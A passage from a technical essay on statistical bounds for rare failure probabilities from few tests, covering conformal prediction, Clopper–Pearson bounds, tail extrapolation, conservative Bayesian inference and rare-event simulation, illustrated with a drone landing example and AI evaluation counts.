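Confidence bounds need a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The Clopper–Pearson calculation requires independent flights with the same failure probability. If all the flights use one airframe, which may have a misaligned sensor, the calculation can still hold for that airframe, but it doesn't bound the failure probability of the next airframe built.

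### How much coverage varies between campaigns

The prediction sets have the same problem as the bound. The true coverage of the drone's 92% set depends on the value of the 23rd smallest calibration score, so it varies from campaign to campaign.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, derive the distribution of this coverage. Suppose that the scores are independent and come from one continuous distribution. If we replace each score with the probability that a new score is no larger, the 24 results behave like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The coverage of a set that uses the k-th smallest score is then the k-th smallest of n such numbers. This has a Beta distribution:

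coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The distribution's mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal guarantee from before. For the drone's 92% set, the distribution is Beta(23, 2), so coverage has about a 42% chance of being below 92% and a 5% chance of being below 81.7%. For the 96% set, which uses the largest calibration error, coverage has a 5% chance of being below 88.3%.

These numbers match the Clopper–Pearson bounds in the table because coverage below some level c means that at least k of the n random numbers fell below c, which is a binomial calculation. The chance of an error larger than all 24 observed ones is 4% on average, and it exceeds 11.7% in 5% of campaigns.

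More tests make shortfalls in coverage smaller but not less common. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues find that with 100 calibration results and a target of 90%, around 46% of conformal predictors have a true coverage below 90%, but only about 10% have a true coverage below 86%.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) had already found this variation in failure predictors, which are models that raise an alarm when they expect a robot to fail. In a toy problem, the predictor sees one random number but not a second, and the robot fails if their sum is too large. Conformal predictors with an error target of 5% met the target on average, but the paper reports that "many" individual predictors missed it. It shows this with bars of one standard deviation and doesn't count the misses. For split conformal predictors with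 continuous scores, the Beta law gives a rough idea of the count. About 38% miss a 5% target with 19 calibration results, and the share rises towards half as calibration results are added.

Farid and colleagues preferred PAC-Bayes bounds, which come from learning theory and limit a predictor's expected error with high probability over the training data. As the number of samples n grows, these bounds tighten in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the conformal guarantee, which tightens in proportion to 1/n. Their drone experiment used 20,000 simulated environments for training, so it offers little help to a company with 24 flights. They also thought it would be hard to reduce the share of poor predictors within conformal prediction.

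In the split version, it is fairly easy to make the coverage at least a chosen minimum with a chosen confidence. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing the rank k to achieve this. Suppose the company wants at least 80% coverage with 95% confidence. The usual 80% set uses the 20th smallest error, 1.02 m, and has about a 46% chance of covering less than 80%. Under the Beta law, the 23rd smallest error, 1.60 m, is the first that meets the requirement, so the set extends 1.60 m either side of the prediction instead of 1.02 m.

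Anyone implementing this should know that the paper's equation for finding the rank mistakenly sets the probability of falling below the minimum coverage to 1 − α instead of α. A formula in the appendix, for the minimum coverage of an existing predictor, correctly uses α.

The paper acknowledges that the wider sets may be less informative, and suggests lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence if they are too wide. With few tests, lowering one of these may be unavoidable. Even the largest of 24 errors gives only 92% confidence of at least 90% coverage, so the company would need more flights to have 95% confidence of that coverage. For large calibration sets, the new method and the usual one give nearly the same answer.

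### Can a conformal guarantee serve as a confidence bound?

In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three 2024 papers on the safety of control systems were wrong to derive a limit on the failure probability directly from the Beta law of conformal prediction. The papers relied on Vovk's 2012 theorem that, for levels chosen in advance, the prediction set has a coverage of at least 1 − E with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. They in effect scored each run as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and took the theorem to mean that the failure probability is at most E.

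Coppola and Mazo show the problem using an example with only two tests. At an error level of two-thirds or more, the prediction set excludes failure unless both tests failed, in which case it contains every outcome. For E = 0.9, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 10% in at least 81% of campaigns.

Now suppose the system fails 95% of the time. Both tests fail in about 90% of campaigns, and the set then contains every outcome, so it is certain to cover the next one but is uninformative. In the other 10%, the set contains only safe outcomes and has a 5% chance of covering the next one. The theorem holds, because 90% is more than 81%, but only the uninformative sets meet its guarantee. An engineer who sees one success and one failure might conclude, with 81% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.9. For this system, that conclusion would always be false.

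Coppola and Mazo conclude that this form of conformal prediction cannot provide a confidence interval for a failure probability, although they leave open whether another formulation could. Their conclusion seems slightly too strong, because an engineer could decide before testing to report a bound of E if the prediction set excludes failure and 1 otherwise. The reported bound is too low only when the true failure probability exceeds E and the set excludes failure, and the theorem limits the chance of that to δ. In the two-test example, the engineer would report 1, which is never too low, in about 90% of campaigns, so the bound is correct more often than the guaranteed 81%.

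For the drone, a rule of this type based on the largest of the 24 scores would give a bound of 0.117 if no test failed, the same as Clopper–Pearson. After one failure it would give 1, while Clopper–Pearson would give 0.183. So Coppola and Mazo's advice to certify a failure probability with the standard binomial methods still looks right. They also point out that one of the three papers chose its levels after looking at the calibration data, which the theorem does not allow.

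### When the average hides the dangerous flights

So far, we have assumed that p is the same for every flight. In practice, p depends on the conditions, so the supremum bound can be badly wrong for the flights that matter most.

Suppose that 90% of flights take place in calm air, where the model predicts a landing 0.2 m from the centre and is always exactly right. The other 10% take place in gusts, where the model predicts 1.2 m but the drone always lands 2.0 m further out, at 3.2 m, and fails. The true failure probability is therefore 0 in calm air, 1 in gusts and 0.10 overall.

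The company uses the absolute error as its score. On a calm day, the failure region is 2.8 m from the prediction. No calibration error is that large, so the bound is 0.04. On a gusty day, the region is only 1.8 m away. Every gusty test flight had an error of 2.0 m, so the bound is (1 + number of gusty tests) / 25. On average, 2.4 of the 24 tests take place in gusts, so the mean bound is 3.4/25 = 0.136, even though the gusty flight is certain to fail.

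The mean bound over all flights is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.136, or about 0.05, which is half the true failure rate of 0.10. If the company had ignored the model and used the landing distance as its score, the mean bound would have been 0.136 on every flight. Using the model rightly lowered the bound for calm flights but did not raise it in gusts.

Strong validity still holds. A failure requires a gusty flight, so the chance of a low bound together with a failure is 0.1 times the chance that the tests included few gusts:

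| α | Chance that the bound is at most α and the drone fails |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.08 | 0.029 |
| 0.12 | 0.056 |
| 0.16 | 0.079 |
| 0.20 or more | at most 0.100 |

Every value in the right-hand column is below α. But in 79% of campaigns, the company would report a bound of 0.16 or less for a gusty flight. Because gusts are uncommon, the guarantee can hold overall even if the bound is far too low for every gusty flight.

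The company could fix this problem by calibrating calm and gusty flights separately. Every test error in the gusty group would be at least 1.8 m, so the bound for that group would be 1. It would also be 1 if there were no gusty tests, because a group with no tests always gives 1/1. With two gusty tests, the 22 calm tests would give a bound of 1/23, or about 0.043. But the company has to know which conditions to separate, and each further division leaves fewer tests in each group. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues proposed their method with this kind of grouping in mind, because an aircraft designer may have very little data for a particular region of the aircraft.

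### Is the average enough for a single flight?

A defender of the marginal guarantee could reply that the company wants to know about one flight. The drone will fly only once, and its chance of failing is 4% whether the failure probability is exactly 4% or equally likely to be 0% or 8%. On this view, the company doesn't need a confidence bound, because such a bound concerns the long-run frequency of failure.

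*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) takes the opposite side, objecting that conformal guarantees average over unobserved data sets instead of using the tests at hand. But its analysis also partly supports the reply. It treats the n observed results as dividing the total probability into n + 1 pieces of unknown size, with every division equally likely. After 24 successful tests, the worst case is that the entire last piece is failure. The size of this piece has a mean of 1/25, or 0.04, and a 95th percentile of 0.117. The supremum bound is then the mean of this distribution and the Clopper–Pearson bound is its 95th percentile, and only the mean matters for the risk of a single flight.

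However, this requires the distribution of the pieces to stay the same after the company has seen the results. An engineer who knows that half of all earlier drones of this design failed would have good reason to reject 0.04, even after a test campaign with no failures.

The reply works well if the company commits to a policy before it tests. Suppose it will make one flight if all 24 tests succeed and none otherwise. The chance that the company flies and the drone fails is p(1 − p)²⁴, which is at most about 1.5% for any p, because a dangerous drone is unlikely to pass all the tests and a safe one is unlikely to fail in flight.

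A regulator, by contrast, sees only the companies that ask for approval. If every applicant's drone fails 8% of the time and the regulator approves those that report 0.04, then 8% of the approved drones fail on their next flight. The marginal guarantee counts the 86.5% of companies that did not report 0.04 as successes, but those companies do not make the approved drones any safer for the people below.

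The reply is also weaker when one campaign supports many flights. If the company makes 1,000 flights after a clean campaign, the average number of failures in service per campaign is still at most 15. For a drone with p = 0.08, the average is about 11. But the drone never enters service after 86.5% of campaigns, and it fails about 80 times in service after each of the rest. Anyone who has to license a particular drone for regular use should therefore prefer the confidence bound of 0.117.

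Even for a single flight, the company usually knows something about the conditions. On a gusty day, the pilot in the earlier example needs the failure probability in gusts, which is 1, and an average over all weather is misleading. A confidence bound has the same problem, because 0.117 is also a limit on the failure rate over calm and gusty flights together.

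## How small a failure probability can a few tests support?

The drone's supremum bound can never fall below 1/25, or 0.04, however far the failure region lies from the test results. If the company moved to an empty airfield, where only a landing more than 50 m from the centre would count as a failure, the bound would still be 0.04, because the formula always includes the next flight in its count.

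In general, the *smallest reportable bound* is 1/(n + 1), for any failure region that contains at least one possible outcome. Only more tests can lower this minimum, because the method uses just the order of the scores. If new software halved every one of the drone's errors, the minimum would still be 0.04.

### Could another method give a smaller number?

Suppose that some other method never gives a value above b when all n tests are free of failures, and that it is strongly valid whatever the distribution of outcomes. Let each run fail independently with probability ε. The chance of n clean tests followed by a failure is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Whenever this happens, the method has given a value of at most b and the next run has failed. Strong validity at level b limits the chance of that combination to b, so

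b ≥ ε(1 − ε)ⁿ for every ε.

The right-hand side is largest at ε = 1/(n + 1), which gives

b ≥ (1/(n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ.

For 24 tests, the least value that any such method could give is 0.04 × 0.375, or about 0.015. As n grows, the second factor falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, but stays above it, so the smallest reportable bound is always less than 2.72 times the least value.

Knowing how far the tests were from failure doesn't help. A drone might land 0.2 m from the centre with probability 1 − ε and 50 m away otherwise. If it passes all 24 tests, the landings are identical and nearly perfect, and the same calculation applies.

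For independent runs, the company can reach the limit of 0.015 by reporting 0.015 after a clean campaign and 1 after any failure. This equals the 1.5% risk of its policy of flying once after a clean campaign. But the same kind of rule would let a company report 5% after only seven clean flights, which mostly shows that strong validity is a weak guarantee.

If we assume only that runs are exchangeable, even this small saving disappears. Suppose the company owns 25 batteries, one of which is faulty and will make its flight fail, and uses each battery once in random order. The chance that the first 24 flights, the tests, are clean and the 25th fails is 1/25, or 0.04. A method that is strongly valid for all exchangeable runs must therefore give a bound of at least 0.04 after 24 clean tests, so no such method can improve on the supremum bound here.

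### How many clean tests does a target require?

To report a target t, the supremum bound needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ t. A 95% confidence bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound from before, needs (1 − t)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If no test fails, the smallest numbers of tests are:

| Target failure probability | Tests for the supremum bound | Tests for a 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
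| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The confidence bound needs about three times as many tests because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0.

Nuclear engineers know 59 as Wilks's number, after the statistician Samuel Wilks, who worked on tolerance limits in the early 1940s. They run a computer simulation of a reactor accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and record the highest fuel temperature. The chance that all 59 runs miss the hottest 5% of possible results is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would stay at or below the highest temperature they recorded.

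The table applies only when no test fails, and even a good system may fail one. A drone that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests. With one failure, the company would need 39 tests in total for a supremum bound of 5% and 93 for a confidence bound of 5%.

Whether these numbers are practical depends on the system. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a target of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. A warehouse robot could handle 30,000 items in a test programme. Even the supremum bound would require about a billion flight hours without a failure for the aircraft, or more than 100,000 years of continuous flying.

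### More than one future run

The smallest reportable bound concerns one future run. If the company plans m flights after n tests, all n + m flights are exchangeable and no scores are tied, each flight is equally likely to have the worst score. The chance that at least one future flight scores worse than every test is therefore

m/(n + m).

With 24 tests and 6 flights, the chance is 6/30 = 0.20. Adding six bounds of 0.04 would give 0.24, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once. With as many flights as tests, the chance is one half. To keep it at 5%, the company would need 19 tests per flight, or 114 tests for six flights.

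If the score is the landing distance, the chance that all n tests are clean and at least one of m later flights fails is at most m/(n + m). The actual chance may be lower, because a flight can score worse than every test without failing. For 24 tests and 1,000 later flights, the limit is 98%, which is almost useless for a drone in regular service.

Tests of advanced AI systems can be just as scarce. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has a suite of 228 tasks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only 5 of them last 16 hours or more. The UK AI Security Institute, in its reports of April and May 2026, gave results for 10 attempts on a practice network for testing cyberattacks. If none of 5 results counted as a failure, the smallest reportable bound would be 1/6, or 0.17, and the 95% confidence bound would be 0.45. For 10 results, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.26.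 These figures are only illustrations, and they leave aside whether such tasks represent real use.

Testing a language model on ordinary questions is easy, but the tests cover only a tiny fraction of its use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. After 1,000 test queries, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the next million will score worse than all of them. To draw a more useful conclusion, a developer has to assume something about the queries that the test missed.

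### Assuming a shape for the tail

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, so an analyst can fit one of these shapes to the largest observed values and extend it beyond them.

Jones and colleagues did this for harmful answers from language models. For each query, they measured the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. This gives more information than a pass or a fail, because a query that has produced only refusals may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something dangerous. They converted p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumed that the tail of ψ has the shape known as Gumbel. Under this assumption, if 1 query in N has a score above Q(N), then for large N

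log(1/N) = a·Q(N) + b,

where a and b are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended the line to larger N.

Suppose, as an invented example of what the line implies, that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the assumed shape it shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 would then reach 10⁻²·⁶⁷, and one in 100,000 would reach 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries might well produce no harmful answer, yet the forecast is that a few queries in a large deployment would produce one fairly often.

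To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler model, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a safety case can't easily rely on forecasts that are too low a third of the time. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

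With 24 tests, the assumed shape largely determines the answer. Suppose the company fits two tails to the drone's ten largest errors, all of which are above 0.55 m. The first is exponential, so the chance of exceeding an error s falls by the same factor with each extra metre:

(10/24) × exp(−(s − 0.55)/0.564).

The second is a power law, in which it falls by the same factor with each doubling of s:

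(10/24) × (s/0.55)^(−1.605).

The constants 0.564 and 1.605 are standard estimates from the ten errors. For the flight with a predicted distance of 0.8 m, the results are:

| Landing at least this far out | Supremum bound | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 5 m | 0.04 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 10 m | 0.04 | 0.00000009 | 0.0045 |

The two tails give roughly similar results at 3 m, close to the data. At 10 m they differ by a factor of about 50,000, and ten errors, all 2.30 m or less, aren't enough to tell which is right. The supremum bound stays at 0.04 because it doesn't depend on the choice of tail.

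Assuming a shape for the whole distribution is a stronger version of the same idea. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, assume that the score inside a two-class classifier follows a normal distribution. In a simulation with 200 test cases from one class, the classifier got 3% wrong. The fitted normal distribution gave an error rate of 2.7%, and allowing for uncertainty in its mean and spread raised this to an estimated upper bound of 7.3%. The ordinary 95% binomial bound for 6 errors in 200 is about 5.8%, so the assumption did not give a tighter bound. It would have mattered more if there had been no errors, because the bound from the normal distribution would still depend on how far the scores were from the threshold. Günther and Liggesmeyer acknowledge that their bound is approximate, because they replace an unknown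 average with its observed value.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how carefully it was designed and how similar systems have performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires expressing this knowledge as a full prior distribution for the failure probability. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor cannot justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial description of the prior and reports the worst-case result among all priors that fit it.

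In the simplest version, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply to autonomous vehicles, the assessor supplies one number, θ. This is the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have a fault, each run fails independently with an unknown probability q. After n clean tests, the worst-case probability that the next run fails is the largest value, over all q, of

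(1 − θ) q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The numerator contains q(1 − q)ⁿ, the same chance of n clean tests and then a failure that limited every strongly valid method. For the drone's 24 clean flights, the formula gives:

| Prior probability of no fault, θ | Worst-case probability that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.0016 |

A prior θ of about 12% gives 0.04, the same as the supremum bound, but the two figures mean different things. The Bayesian figure is what someone with that prior should believe after seeing these 24 flights, while the supremum bound has only a marginal guarantee. With θ = 0 the worst case is 1, because the assessor has given no reason to rule out a drone that nearly always fails and was extraordinarily lucky.

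For θ = 0.5, the worst case is a faulty drone that fails on about 5% of flights. A drone that failed more often would probably have failed during the tests, and one that failed less often would be less dangerous on the next flight. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for more detailed partial priors, which can assign probabilities to several ranges of q. If q* is the critical failure probability in the worst-case prior, the smallest probability of m clean runs after n clean tests is

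(1 − q*)ᵐ × (n + m)/n.

The worst-case prior depends on the question. A prior that gives a conservative estimate for the next 100 runs may not give one for whether the failure probability is below 1%, so an assessor has to find the worst-case prior for each question separately.

A strong prior can support a much longer period of use. With θ = 0.9, Bishop and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 0.94 that a system will have no mishap in future use five times as long as its past use. For the drone, that means 120 flights after 24 tests. Without the prior, the chance that at least one of those flights scores worse than every test is 120/144, or 83%.

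Bishop and colleagues propose using such results to expand a fleet in stages, with each failure-free period justifying a longer one. A growing fleet completes the same number of runs in less time. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, an allowance of five times the runs completed so far lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as those runs took.

For longer periods, the tests add almost nothing to the prior. To have 95% confidence of no mishap over a period 100 times as long as past operation, the assessor needs a prior θ of about 0.95. Past failures also give reason to be careful about high priors. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development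 and verification.

A prior of 0.9 that there is no fault may be reasonable for a driverless crane in a factory, but hardly for a car on public roads. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, therefore let θ be the prior probability that the failure probability is at most some small engineering goal ε. To claim a failure probability below p with confidence c after a clean record, the number of miles needed is roughly

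ln(c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)) / (p − ε).

Here, p is human drivers' rate of about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and ε is a rate a hundred times lower. The classical calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers. The conservative Bayesian calculation requires 69 million with θ = 0.9 and 476 million with θ = 0.1. An assessor with little initial trust in the design therefore needs more miles than the classical method requires.

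For the drone, solving the same formula exactly gives a 95% bound of 0.032 after 24 flights without a failure if the assessor was already 90% sure that the failure probability was at most 0.001. If the assessor was only 10% sure of this, the bound is 0.19. The Clopper–Pearson bound, 0.117, lies between them.

Failure-free tests cannot support a claim below ε, however many are run, because the prior contains no information about smaller failure probabilities. Failures also remove the advantage of a strong prior. In an example with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues find that the classical method needs about 5 billion miles to support its claim, while conservative Bayesian inference with θ = 0.9 needs 79 billion.

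These calculations assume that runs are independent and have a constant failure probability. Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that even small departures from these assumptions can change the conclusions significantly. Their more recent paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), examines a problem with the records. A vehicle's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a hazard, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

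*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors and shares information between related tasks. A model's results on Python programming, for instance, affect the estimate for C++, which helps when one of them has few tests. The output is a range for the probability that the next tasks will all succeed. The method assumes that the related tasks are similar, and this assumption takes the place of further tests. It also assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent whose earlier actions affect its later ones.

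### Knowing how much each input can matter

Concentration inequalities limit how far a quantity is likely to be from its average. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, applies directly to a count of failures. After n independent tests without a failure, the failure probability is at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. For 24 tests and 95% confidence this is 0.25, more than twice the Clopper–Pearson bound. Reaching 1% would take 14,979 tests instead of 299. Nobody should use Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose, since the binomial calculation is exact and just as easy on a computer.

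A concentration inequality becomes more useful if the engineers know how the system responds to its inputs. Suppose the landing distance depends on several independent inputs, such as wind and payload, and changing input i alone can never move the landing by more than Dᵢ metres. McDiarmid's inequality then states that

P(landing distance ≥ mean + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / ΣDᵢ²).

If there are ten such inputs, each with a limit of 0.5 m, the sum of the squares is 2.5. If the mean landing distance is known to be 0.8 m, the chance of landing at 3.0 m or more is at most exp(−2 × 2.2² / 2.5), or about 0.021. But the company has only a sample mean. If the 24 test landings average 0.8 m, the same inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean is at most 0.40 m higher, and the bound rises to 0.074. This is still lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.117.

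The improvement comes entirely from the ten limits. Günther and Liggesmeyer describe earlier work on this approach and note that the estimates become tighter as more is known about the system, but that the approach can require impractically many tests when little is known. A limit of 0.5 m would be hard to justify for a drone controlled by a neural network, because a small change in a camera image might make the network misidentify the pad, and that one input could then move the landing by any distance.

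### Choosing the design from the same tests

*Scenario optimisation* is a method from control engineering for choosing a design that works in every sampled situation. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show how closely it is related to conformal prediction. Suppose a designer chooses d numbers to minimise a cost, subject to one requirement from each of n independent tests, and drops r of the requirements by a prescribed procedure. For the class of convex problems they consider, the probability that the design violates the requirement from a new run is on average at most

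(r + d)/(n + 1).

With one number to choose and nothing dropped, this is again 1/(n + 1). For example, the drone company could paint the smallest safety circle around the pad's centre that contains all 24 landings. It chooses only the radius, so the next landing falls outside the circle with an average probability of at most 1/25. If the company drops the worst landing and shrinks the circle to fit the other 23, the limit is 2/25. Conformal prediction gives the same limits for the 24th and 23rd smallest scores.

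If the company also moves the circle's centre to make the circle as small as possible, it chooses three numbers, and the limit rises to 3/25, or 0.12. Scenario optimisation lets the company use the same flights to design the circle and to judge it, which split conformal prediction wouldn't allow. In exchange, the limit has the extra d in its numerator, so the method doesn't lower the minimum for a given number of tests.

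Another version of the bound has a stated confidence level. With 24 tests and three free numbers, the chance of landing outside the circle is at most 0.24 with 95% confidence, which is also the Clopper–Pearson bound for two failures in 24 tests.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with the *holdout method*, which tests a finished design on new runs and applies the binomial calculation. All three confidence guarantees assume independent runs from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires the analyst to fix the error level before seeing how many runs violate the design. To use the observed number, Dietrich and colleagues divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among all possible numbers of violations. With 24 tests there are 25 possibilities,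 so each gets 0.2%. If none of the tests violates the design, the resulting bound on the failure probability is 0.23, about twice the holdout method's 0.117. This is a further reason to follow Coppola and Mazo's advice and use a binomial method for a simple count of failures.

### Simulating rare failures

If a company has a good simulator, it can run far more tests in simulation than in reality. But ordinary simulation also becomes slow when failures are rare, because a failure with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion runs. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous runs more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(y) is the normal probability of a run y and q(y) is its probability under the altered simulation, the estimate from N altered runs is

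(1/N) × sum of p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) over the runs that fail.

Suppose strong gusts occur on 1 simulated flight in 1,000. The company changes the simulator so that they occur on half the flights, and counts each failure in a gust as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 altered flights fail, all in gusts, the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.0002. In 1,000 ordinary simulated flights, probably only one or two would have had strong gusts.

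The company has to know how often gusts occur, and the simulated drone has to respond to them as the real one does. Differences between a simulator and the real system can make the estimated risk too low, as He and colleagues warn. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods for autonomous vehicles typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

Language models have an advantage here because developers can sample from the actual model instead of a simulation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a specified kind of output in response to a fixed prompt. The method changes the model's weights to make that output more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each sample by p(y)/q(y), the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered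 one. Before the rare output has appeared, a substitute signal guides the changes by indicating when the model is getting closer to producing it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. The models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the setting where results were easiest to check, even counting the training of the altered model. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

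That is very precise for so few samples, but it is an estimate, not an upper bound. If the altered model rarely produces one of the ways the failure can occur, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high. An analyst who has seen only the low estimates may not notice the problem.

*Multilevel splitting* instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of a danger score s, and the last level L_K marks failure, then

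P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Six levels, each reached from the one before with a probability of 10%, give a probability of one in a million. At each level, the method discards the runs that haven't reached it, then copies the others and varies the copies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to the internal activations of small language models with one, two or four layers. It estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

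Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling over the inputs often failed to find any input that produced the rarest fragments, so it gave an estimate of zero. Splitting reduced this problem, but its estimates are biased if the distribution it fits to the activations is wrong. An older method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, tended to give estimates that were too high. It sometimes did better than splitting when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A safety assessor may well prefer it for that reason, although it is not guaranteed to overestimate.

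In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without training a second model. As the original model generates its answers, they periodically shift sampling towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare failure, judging from the model's internal representations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks, for both small and large models.

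Even with these methods, developers need to know what the system will face in use. Yang and colleagues' estimate applies to one prompt, so a developer who wants the failure rate over all prompts must also know how often each kind of prompt occurs. The drone company's estimate of 0.0002 likewise depends on its simulator. The 24 real flights could reveal a serious error in how the simulator models ordinary landings, but they can't show whether it correctly models a kind of gust that none of them encountered.

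## What if the tests do not resemble the system's real use?

The 24 test flights support a bound on the next flight only if all 25 are exchangeable, which makes the next flight no more likely than any test flight to have the worst score. A company could meet this condition by freezing the drone's hardware and software, drawing each test's conditions at random from those it expects in service, and counting every result. Few test campaigns do all this. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) name the shift from training to deployment as one reason the learned parts of autonomous systems are fragile.

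A mismatch is dangerous when use is harder than the tests, because the bound may then be too low. If the engineers test mainly in rough weather and the drone then flies mainly in calm air, the bound will usually be too high, which is safe. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that nobody can tell the direction of the error in advance without further assumptions.

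### How test campaigns break exchangeability

Engineers usually choose test conditions to span a range, not to match how often each condition occurs. *Evaluating Imprecise Probabilities in Fusion Plasma Surrogates Using Conformal Prediction* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for machine-learning models that replace slow simulations of fusion plasma. The training inputs usually lie on an even grid, but designers want to know about inputs with a different distribution.

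Motors wear gradually, so the next flight always has the most worn ones, and its chance of having the worst score is higher than 1 in 25.

Repairs change the system suddenly, and they can also tempt a company to keep restarting its tests until it gets a good result. Suppose the company scores flights by landing distance, repairs the drone after every failed landing and restarts the count because the repaired drone is a new system. It stops after 10 clean flights in a row and reports 1/11, or about 0.09. If the repairs achieve nothing and the drone still fails 15% of the time, the company needs only about 27 flights on average to reach 10 in a row. It then reports a figure below the true failure rate, which breaks strong validity. To avoid this, the company should decide in advance how many flights to make after the last repair, and report the outcome whatever the result.

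The company may also send the drone only to sites where test landings went well, so that the conditions of use depend on the test results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this case, called feedback covariate shift, from the standard one, in which the conditions of use are fixed beforehand. The standard corrections don't apply to feedback covariate shift, but researchers have developed others that do.

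An adversary breaks exchangeability on purpose. Someone who paints a false landing pad will choose where and when the drone is most likely to fail. The next flight may then be almost certain to score worse than every ordinary flight the company has tested, however many there were.

### Several results from one session

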